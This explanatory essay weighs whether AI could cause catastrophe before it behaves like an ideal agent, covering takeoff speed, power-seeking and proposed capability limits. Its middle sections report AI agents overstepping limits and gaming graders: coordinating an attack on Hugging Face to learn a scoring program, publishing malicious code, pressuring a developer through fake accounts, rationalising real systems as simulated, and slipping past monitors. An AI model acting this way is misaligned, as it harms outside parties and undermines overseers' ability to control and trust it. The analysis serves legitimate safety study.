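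Existing theories of ideal agents explain little about how to find proofs. An agent with AIXI's unlimited time to think would not need to search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because it would already know whether the hypothesis was true. The critic is therefore right that a theory of ideal agents is a poor guide to this kind of research.

### Language models in a sealed box

Steven Byrnes doubts that language models could keep making discoveries without people. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he asks whether millions of language models would develop new sciences and technologies if they were sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity did something like this between 30,000 BC and today, without outside help.

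Byrnes considers two ways the models could build on their discoveries. They could write textbooks for later models to read before starting work. He thinks this would fail because models handle a large body of interlocking ideas badly if nothing like it was in their training. Or the box could keep updating the models' weights, but then it would need the kind of standard for choosing ideas that Byrnes expects to displace the influence of human text. If it instead kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up over the centuries until the whole system went wrong. He concludes that a box that made centuries of progress would either need ruthless agents from the start or end up creating them.

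One reader objected that a model that really imitated people would invent things such as writing, as people did. Byrnes answered with the example of Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. A model can imitate Joe before or after that month, but Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate the learning in between well enough to apply that learning process to a subject nobody has ever studied.

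The same reader asked whether clever people who could remember only the last hour might still invent things if they had very good notes. Byrnes thought not. He imagined people from a century before linear algebra existed, each working on it for an hour and then handing over to a newcomer. Linear algebra is a dense web of concepts, including matrices, determinants and eigenvectors, and a newcomer needs much more than an hour to get used to them. Nobody would get far enough to add anything, however good the notes.

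*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues, more optimistically, that text and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Updating a model while it works currently tends to make it forget what it knew, and the paper presents text and memory as the likely path if nobody solves this problem. The Navier–Stokes project gives this view some support, since thousands of agents built a long argument while passing one another 2.7 million messages. However, those agents had already learned the relevant mathematics in training and could read a stored copy of the internet, so the project did little to test whether text and memory are enough for learning an unfamiliar subject.

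Another commenter suggested that an AI could judge new ideas by the values it already has. People do this when they pursue a smaller goal and notice that succeeding no longer serves what they care about. Judging ideas this way would give the box a standard other than ruthless success, though its values could still drift over the centuries.

Mathematics has an unusually safe standard, because a proof checker could run in the box forever and stop false theorems from accumulating. The objective also concerns proofs rather than the world outside. But the box could meet that objective by endlessly proving sums such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3. To create a new field, it would need to judge which definitions and questions were worth pursuing. Byrnes's demand for some standard beyond the checker is therefore reasonable even in mathematics, the subject where AI has done best.

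However, automating research is much easier than succeeding in Byrnes's sealed box. AI only has to do most of the work of a science, while people can supply new data, choose problems and discard bad ideas. It doesn't have to start a new field, which most human scientists never do either. Even if Byrnes is right about the box, AI could automate most research decades before anyone builds an AI that could succeed in one.

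### From proofs to the rest of science

In mathematics, AI can now find and check proofs of hard problems that people have already stated, faster than anyone expected. In 2022, Lance Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. By November 2026, it was finding the proofs itself, according to *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). Fortnow still thinks AI won't come up with the techniques needed for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

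Such expectations have not lasted long lately. In October OpenAI showed that two *n*-by-*n* matrices can be multiplied in about *n*^2.25 steps, fewer than previously known. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, describe waiting to see whether anyone would improve on that figure. Before the end of November, OpenAI proved that figure optimal for a standard type of computation, a possibility Gasarch had never considered.

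Whether this amounts to most of the work of mathematics depends on how much of that work is finding proofs. Mathematicians also choose problems, build theories and explain results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's own manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them. If mathematics is mainly about understanding, much of the work remains after a proof has been machine-checked.

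AI research is the science that matters most to the timing dispute, and only parts of it can be checked quickly. Coding is one of those parts, because tests show whether a program works, so an AI can make many attempts. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, but its share of the code can be much larger than its share of the work. If researchers spend 30% of their time on code and AI takes over 90% of that, it has taken over 27% of their work. Genewein and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the automation of AI research "has only just begun". Deciding whether a new test measures the right thing is slower and less certain than running code, and METR's staff found that none of the tests models designed for them were useful.

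Other fields vary in the same way. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and checked them itself. A security flaw is relatively quick to confirm because one can try to exploit it. They also mention groups of AI agents that hold tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. The agents can choose the most convincing hypothesis in an afternoon, but finding out whether the drug works requires a trial on patients.

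When checks are slow, the quality of each choice matters much more. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a year, each with a 1% chance of success, will wait ten years on average for a success. Faster computers won't shorten the wait unless they also improve the choice of experiments, perhaps through better simulations. Defenders of agent foundations have a stronger case here than in mathematics, since a system that can't try 500 times has to judge well the first time. But a model that raised the success rate to 20% by imitating the best experimenters would cut the average wait to six months, and it could still be far from an ideal agent.

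## Whether catastrophe requires an agent close to the ideal

A defender of agent foundations can accept that AI will automate research while it is still far from an ideal agent, and hope that the theory will fit AI by the time it could cause a catastrophe. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how the catastrophe would happen. In some scenarios an AI plans for years to gain power, while in others it only has to fail at a bad moment.

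### Five routes, from least agency to most

| Route | What the AI has to do | What a theory of ideal agents adds |
|---|---|---|
| Accident in a critical system | Make a bad mistake while controlling something dangerous | Almost nothing, since ideal agents don't behave erratically |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Do ordinary work better or more cheaply than people | Perhaps something about the companies and governments involved, but little about each AI |
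| Misuse | Carry out a harmful person's plan | Little, because the person supplies the goal |
| Reckless pursuit of a task | Keep working toward an assigned goal past the limits people set | A warning that the AI may treat rules as obstacles to get around |
| Deliberate power-seeking | Make plans, understand what power is good for and keep seeking it | Reasons why very different goals could lead to the same behavior |

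The ranking is rough because someone who wanted to build a weapon might use an AI only to look up information, which requires no agency from the AI, or might hand it the whole project, which requires a lot.

If AI fails mostly through inconsistency, as Hägele and colleagues suspect, most accidents should stay local. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each run a small part of a power grid, and each makes a serious mistake on one day in 1,000. If the mistakes are independent, about ten copies fail on a typical day, and engineers can prepare for that with backups. But all 10,000 fail together if the same conditions cause the same mistake in every copy. So an accident could become a catastrophe without the AI having a goal, if one system controls too much or many systems share a flaw.

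People already misuse AI on a smaller scale. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The model needs no lasting goals of its own, because a person can pursue an aim for years and start a new session with the model each day. Knowing what the model can do and who can use it is more useful for preventing misuse than knowing how an ideal agent would choose.

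### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose control of its future without AI making a coordinated bid for power. Its argument starts from the fact that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, pay for labor makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because the customer has earned wages too.

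If AI did most of this work more cheaply, people would earn less and have less influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent citizens whose labor it no longer needed. Firms that kept strict human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. Companies that grew rich by replacing people could spend the money on changing laws and public opinion. People might stay comfortable for a long time while their influence declined, or AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy.

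Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent gradual loss of control. It could happen even if every AI involved did only routine work, such as bookkeeping, and did it as instructed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the combined result of many agents of varying competence. A theory of strong optimizers might still help, because Kulveit and colleagues think AI could follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. A company run by AI, for example, might pursue profit with less hesitation than human staff would.

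Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. The feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how those technologies developed. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could similarly cause upheaval before the AI exists.

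This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but upheaval could also leave people worse off. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that people might, for example, try to protect their economic position through the state while companies used their growing wealth to push the state the other way.

A bigger problem for the timing argument is that this route may be slow. If people lost their influence over thirty years, AI could become much more like an ideal agent before the loss became permanent. The critic's argument works only if the decisive steps come early or AI remains far from an ideal agent throughout.

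### Carlsmith's three conditions

Deliberate power-seeking is the danger that Yudkowsky and Byrnes mainly have in mind. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, focuses on AI systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
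- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the world around it.

A system with all three could recognize and plan for instrumental goals, such as getting more computing power or avoiding shutdown. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but lacks strategic awareness, because it models nothing beyond the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request counts as a planner only if it chooses its words to advance some objective. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%.

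These conditions are far easier to meet than the ideal. Carlsmith tried not to rely on models of utility maximization. His planner doesn't have to maximize expected utility, plan in every situation, or have simple or constant objectives, and it may consist of many parts that don't plan at all. It only has to be close enough to a planner that people can predict its behavior by treating it as one. One of his standard examples is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco. Many people who can plan such a trip, and presumably many dictators who have seized power, would choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox.

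A defender could answer that predicting an AI's behavior from its objectives and its model of the world is already a rough use of expected utility theory, so a system that meets Carlsmith's conditions has crossed the agency threshold. That is plausible for broad predictions. Theorems on power-seeking may help explain why resisting shutdown would serve many goals, and a fairly good planner could notice the same reason. But expected utility theory also makes finer predictions, such as how an agent will choose between two gambles, and a system could meet all three conditions and still violate those predictions.

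### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

AI agents caused several real security breaches in 2026. In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises that each agent was supposed to complete alone. An estimated 30% to 40% of the exercises were impossible to solve by the permitted methods. OpenAI later let two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist study the records of about 1,300 agents.

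*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents apparently wanted to learn how OpenAI would score the exercises. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring program.

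The agents had found a way to work out the answers within hours, but they wrongly believed that a grader would read their records and reject any answer reached by a forbidden method. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers.

As a group, the agents could plan well. One that was running out of time passed its notes to another agent working on the same exercise with a much larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the rest. But coordination also broke down. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered.

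Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on. They warn that it may have described the agents too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it lied.

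### Anthropic's break-ins

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during hacking exercises. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It did find that the models had acted recklessly and twisted the evidence to justify carrying on.

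In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a company's database. All 15 machines probably belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them, so the damage could easily have been worse.

The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion only about 1% of the time.

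A reminder to stay within the exercise made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. Telling the model plainly that it was dealing with the public internet always kept it from uploading the package by its original route.

Other models were less single-minded. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but the quit command didn't work. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognizing a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, it would probably stop within 130 actions. But if the same cause kept it going each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is more likely.

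In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which are not among the four cases, Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that these actions included using fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. The model was deceiving an outsider, even if it wasn't hiding anything from its testers. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

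### Inconsistent, or consistently wrong

Some of this behavior was erratic. The same model stopped in one replay and continued in another, and it sometimes failed to follow an instruction given a few turns earlier. If inconsistency fully explained these incidents, they would be accidents, and they would show that AI can do real harm while well below the agency threshold.

But much of the error was bias rather than variance. Random mistakes wouldn't send hundreds of agents after the same target, and more than 90% of the agents on the message board during the attack on Hugging Face joined in. In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs.

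A consistent wrong aim, such as passing the test by any means, would explain this and put the models closer to the agency threshold. The effect of training also supports this reading. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack attacked an imitation of Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the company's eight ordinary models did so in any run.

The attempts to quit are harder to explain this way. When Anthropic gave the research model a working way to quit the exercise without penalty, it always quit within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. An agent determined to pass would have kept trying, although one that mainly wanted to avoid a bad score might also have quit.

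The best explanation is probably in between. These models had a strong tendency to finish the assigned task, which grew as they worked, but a clear enough instruction or an easy exit overrode it. A rough account of their goals predicts some of what they did, such as looking for a way around an impossible exercise, but not when they would stop.

Mythos 5's treatment of evidence is especially hard to reconcile with ideal choice. In expected utility theory, an agent's credences don't depend on what it wants, but Mythos 5 seems to have believed whatever allowed it to continue. Someone who knew its evidence and expected it to reason like an ideal agent would have predicted that it would recognize the internet as real and then either stop or attack knowingly. They would have predicted its reasoning better from the simpler rule that a model trained to finish tasks will find excuses to finish them.

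However, Anthropic's tools for interpreting the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that it had doubts it didn't write down. If so, its choices may have been more consistent than its stated beliefs.

### Whether people could recover

None of these incidents came close to a global catastrophe, and Carlsmith's report gives a reason to expect that when systems don't seek power. He compares such systems to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Such an AI can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't fight to keep that power when people intervene. Carlsmith therefore finds it hard to see why people wouldn't notice and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's future. If he is right, only strongly goal-directed systems are likely to cause a permanent loss of control.

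How the incidents ended gives this reply some support. The software repository removed Mythos 5's package within an hour. The attack on Hugging Face faded after many of the agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them. When Hugging Face locked out the rest, some noted that they had lost access and waited for it to return.

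But people did not always notice quickly. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the January incident involving Opus 4.6, which the company found only in August. One of its automated monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify them as harmless. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so it seems a monitor can miss a model's actions even when the model isn't trying to hide them.

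Corrections didn't always last, either. On July 6 OpenAI replaced the system that an earlier group of agents had been using to exchange messages, which erased everything they had posted. By July 8 new agents had built another message board. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

The reply also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe even if the survivors rebuilt everything, and a virus spreads without any agency. Carlsmith notes that pathogens are a closer comparison to power-seeking AI than contamination is, though they lack AI's intelligence. Someone who counts only permanent loss of control as a catastrophe will expect AI to cross the catastrophe threshold later than someone who counts every global disaster,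 even if they agree about what AI will do.

Permanent loss of control may not require a strongly goal-directed AI either. Gradual disempowerment would weaken the elections, strikes and consumer choices through which people normally correct mistakes, so people might be unable to reverse it by the time they wanted to.

The reply is more convincing about a sudden takeover. An AI that seized control would have to withstand people's efforts to stop it, and the agents in July did little to prepare for that. But they already saved their notes and handed projects to successors. An agent that also kept copies of itself running elsewhere would be much harder to shut down, and it could keep those copies without consistent preferences.

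## How takeoff speed sets the length of the interval

If AI becomes transformative before it behaves like an ideal agent, there will be an interval before theories of ideal agents describe it well. The length of that interval depends on how much AI still has to change and how fast it changes. Takeoff speed is the pace at which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Estimates of takeoff speed differ so much that two people who agree on how much AI has to change can disagree on whether the interval will last weeks or decades.

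### Four years or five months

Effective compute, a common measure of the pace of AI, combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms. A company that learns to train the same model on a third of the chips has tripled its effective compute without adding hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year (1.5× from computing power per dollar, 2.5× from investment and 3× from algorithms, multiplied together and rounded down).

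Suppose AI has just automated research, and needs 10,000 times more effective compute to behave almost like an ideal agent. That is four tenfold increases, so it would take four years at the estimated pace and under five months at ten times the pace. Less dramatic changes in the assumptions also matter:

| What keeps growing | Effective compute grows | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Only computing power per dollar | 1.5 times a year | 23 years |
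| Computing power per dollar and algorithms, but not investment | 4.5 times a year | 6 years |
| All three, rounded down | 10 times a year | 4 years |
| All three, with algorithms improving sixfold a year | 22.5 times a year | 3 years |
| All three, at ten times the rounded pace | 10 times every five weeks | Under 5 months |

Genewein and colleagues cite research on recent models as the source of the sixfold figure for algorithms. They warn that each of these factors is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound.

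The figure of 10,000 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much computing power near-ideal behavior would take. Computing power may not be the main thing AI lacks. Hägele and colleagues found that on the hardest questions, larger models made fewer errors, but the remaining errors were no more consistent. If that pattern continued, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would make AI far more capable but still inconsistent. But a better training method might make existing models much more consistent and end the interval without new hardware.

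How fast ability grows also depends on how it scales with effective compute. If each equal step in ability requires ten times more compute, tenfold yearly growth in compute gives one step a year. If ability grows in proportion to compute, it also grows tenfold each year. Genewein and colleagues think either relationship, or anything in between, is possible.

The pace of AI progress has already changed at least once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes came around the time developers introduced reasoning models and began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

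### When AI improves AI

A steady growth rate is a poor assumption once AI does the research that improves AI. Better AI would speed up research, which would produce better AI. This could lead to hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. Mathematically, hyperbolic growth reaches infinity on a particular date, but in practice something always slows it down first. In research, one obvious reason for slowing is that people find the easiest improvements early.

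In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether the feedback from AI improving AI could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. They concentrate on software, meaning the algorithms that turn computing power into ability. Their key number, *r*, is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles.

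Suppose past research adds up to 100 units. If *r* is 1, doubling software efficiency takes another 100 units, the next doubling takes 200, and the one after that takes 400. Suppose also that AI does all the research, and that doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research each month. Each doubling then requires twice as much work as the last, but AI does the work twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time.

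If *r* is 1.5, cumulative research only has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, for each doubling. The three doublings then take 59, 93 and 148 units of work. The work grows by 59% each time and the pace of research by 100%, so each doubling takes 1.59/2, or about 79%, as long as the last. In general, if *T_n* is the time that the *n*th doubling takes,

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

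Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | 10,000-fold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 20 months | 73 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6.6 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 3.6 years |
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 2.3 years |

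With *r* = 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into 6/(1 − 0.794), or about 29 months. No software can become infinitely efficient, so the model has to fail before then. It could still be roughly right for the first 10,000-fold gain, which takes almost all of the 29 months.

The model is extremely sensitive to *r*. If *r* could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5, the same gain could take anywhere from 73 years to a little over two. Eth and Davidson conclude from evidence about how research effort has improved AI algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which in this model means that *r* could be above 1.

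### What the simple model leaves out

Training a new system from scratch takes months, and improving algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. A 10,000-fold gain is a little over 13 doublings, so if each doubling needed a new three-month training run, and those runs never got shorter, the gain would take at least 40 months, however high *r* was. Eth and Davidson consider both bottlenecks and think AI might get around them. In a shorter post about the paper, they point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so further progress could keep shortening both.

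Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model the process in more detail, including estimates of how far software is from its effective limits and how much adding parallel workers speeds up research. A thousand researchers don't finish a project a thousand times as fast as one, since they duplicate work and wait for each other's results.

Duplicated work can make progress slow down instead of speeding up. Suppose that doubling the amount of AI labor raises useful research by only 1.5 times. With *r* = 1.5, the work needed for each doubling still grows by a factor of 1.59, so each doubling takes about 6% longer than the last instead of 21% less time. But human researchers duplicate work too, so an estimate of *r* from past research may already include some of this loss, and subtracting all of it again would count that part twice.

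Other omissions make takeoff look slower than it might be. AI could also help design better chips and build more of them, which *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats as two further feedback loops. These would probably take longer to start, since factories take years to build, but they could sustain progress after software neared its limits.

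The simple model also starts when AI does all AI research, but at present AI does only part of it. Most of the best evidence on how much AI already speeds up this research is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, though METR could share its main conclusions about risk. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it, so access to a company's records is not enough to measure the feedback.

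### A smooth rise or a sudden jump

The best-known dispute about takeoff speed is between Yudkowsky and Christiano. In the scenario Yudkowsky used to advocate, as *Foom & Doom 1* describes it, a small team builds an AI that improves itself and goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Christiano expects a smoother rise, in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so people would notice something extraordinary well before the fastest changes.

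Christiano argues that if a much more powerful way to build AI existed, someone would probably have found it already, because it would be worth a fortune. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with this much profit at stake. But he can think of a few things that people could have invented much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases.

Another argument concerns AI's advantages over people, such as running fast, using more hardware and making copies of itself. Christiano would expect developers to use these advantages early to make up for whatever early AIs do badly, so no unused advantages would be left to cause a jump at human level. Byrnes answers that some part of the process has to be the slowest, and that a smooth rise requires a bottleneck that allows impressive AI but holds off superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think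 of one. His answer shows that the smooth view needs such a bottleneck, but his being unable to think of one is weak evidence that none exists.

Byrnes predicts a sudden jump, but his argument doesn't rely on self-improvement. He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI that learns more like the human brain does. He guesses that once this AI did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research and zero to two calendar years. The whole advance might happen within a single training run.

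He bases this on the difference between imitation and learning from scratch. A language model picks up human knowledge quickly by imitating text, but he thinks it then has trouble going further. An AI that had to learn everything for itself would look useless for a long time, and whatever finally got it to human level would also carry it past that level. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes very little more.

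*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, envisions millions of person-years of research for the same stretch, according to *Foom & Doom 1*. It still predicts that the world will change radically within months, because AIs would do the research. A million copies working at ten times human speed could finish three million person-years of work in under four months. Thirty people would need a year to do the thirty person-years that Byrnes estimates.

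Byrnes explains the difference with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the speed of improvement equals the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. In *AI 2027*, effort and difficulty are both enormous, and effort grows faster. Byrnes expects ordinary effort and, once someone has the right method, very little difficulty.

The two accounts imply similar speeds but very different amounts of warning. A company running a million AI researchers would have transformed its own work before superintelligence arrived, and outsiders would almost certainly notice. Byrnes expects that nobody will have put the new kind of AI to serious use by then, since its developers may still be testing it.

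Both estimates are about AI's abilities and don't cover when AI will choose consistently. If either is right about takeoff speed, a long interval is unlikely unless AI can be superhuman and still be a poor agent.

### An interval that ends without warning

A critic of agent foundations could be right about language models and still be surprised by a new kind of AI. Researchers might test each new language model for circular preferences and persistent goals, find little change for ten years and conclude that the interval will be long. If Byrnes is right, they would be testing the wrong systems, and the interval could end within a single training run at a laboratory nobody was monitoring.

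Trends in effective compute wouldn't provide a warning either, because they describe how current methods improve, and a different learning algorithm would relate computing power to ability differently. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI with such an algorithm could be trained from scratch on something like one consumer gaming chip, with a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using for language models in 2022.

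His main evidence is the human brain. One brain design, simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify, allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets. This shows that a general learning method exists and isn't impossibly complicated, but not that only 30 person-years separate a first impressive version from superintelligence. People might find the method in pieces, each producing a more useful AI than the last, and AI capabilities would then rise fairly smoothly.

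Byrnes expected language models to remain helpful tools, like a programming library, and not to become researchers. The proof that AI agents found for the Navier–Stokes problem makes this harder to believe. If they can do original mathematics, they may also be able to find the new kind of AI. That could make it arrive sooner, but probably at a large company, where people would be more likely to notice. Byrnes anticipated this objection and said he would not much mind being wrong about who finds it, because he is mainly worried about what happens afterwards.

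### Less time to finish the theory

A fast takeoff makes the theory of ideal agents relevant sooner, because AI spends less time in the state that the theory describes badly. It also leaves less time to develop the theory. Suppose that a useful theory would take ten years of work from the end of 2026, and so would be ready at the end of 2036:

| AI automates research | Length of the interval | AI crosses the agency threshold | The theory is ready |
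|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 2 years | End of 2030 | 6 years too late |
| End of 2028 | 20 years | End of 2048 | 12 years early |
| End of 2040 | 2 years | End of 2042 | 6 years early |

The case for working on the theory now is strongest in the last row, because people would have time to finish it but the interval would be too short to leave the work until later. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that human-level AI was probably 5 to 25 years away, which makes something like this row plausible on his view. In the first row, a critic can accept that the theory is about the right systems and still prefer other work, because an unfinished theory may be of little use. With a 20-year interval, people could wait to see which kind of theory they needed.

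AI could also help to develop the theory, but speeding up all research equally wouldn't change the order of events. If AI made all research ten times faster, ten years of work on the theory would take one year, but a four-year gap in ability would close in under five months. The theory would still arrive after the gap had closed. For the theory to be finished in time, AI would have to speed up work on it more than it speeds up the building of better AI.

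That is conceivable, because much of the theory consists of theorems, and computers can check proofs. But someone still has to choose the right definitions, which a proof checker can't do. Byrnes is pessimistic for another reason. He thinks that by the time AI of the new kind could help much with alignment, turning it into a superintelligence would be far easier than doing the alignment research.

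### Attempts to slow the pace

People can also try to lengthen the interval. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own, and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

On November 30, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future* by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The proposal suggests perplexity as a measure. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it does not set the first limit,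 name anyone to check compliance or specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the word that comes next a probability of one half, and the word after that one eighth. The log loss is 1 bit for the first word and 3 bits for the second, an average of 2 bits. The perplexity is 2², or 4, which means the model is as uncertain on average as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often report the average loss itself, called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

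OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki puts log-perplexity on one set of test data at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI has since gone below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Log-perplexity fell much faster in 2026 than before. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027.

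*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on perplexity would catch those gains if they produced better predictions, which is an advantage over a limit on computing power that would miss them.

However, the measure covers only prediction. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own figures, but pointed out that the loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's figures. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement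 learning.

Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had strengthened o3's tendency to act on beliefs about what a grader rewards. A limit on perplexity would not have captured that change. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. If that training also made models more agent-like, the limit could delay the research threshold more than the agency threshold. The interval would then shorten, even though AI progress overall had slowed.

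How much a limit would slow progress is uncertain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that the capability scores of open-weight reasoning models rose 52% as fast when the base model's perplexity stayed fixed (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). At that rate, progress that would normally take four years would take nearly eight. Ivanov doubts whether the result would apply to the leading companies, which could put all their effort into post-training if they were not allowed to improve their base models.

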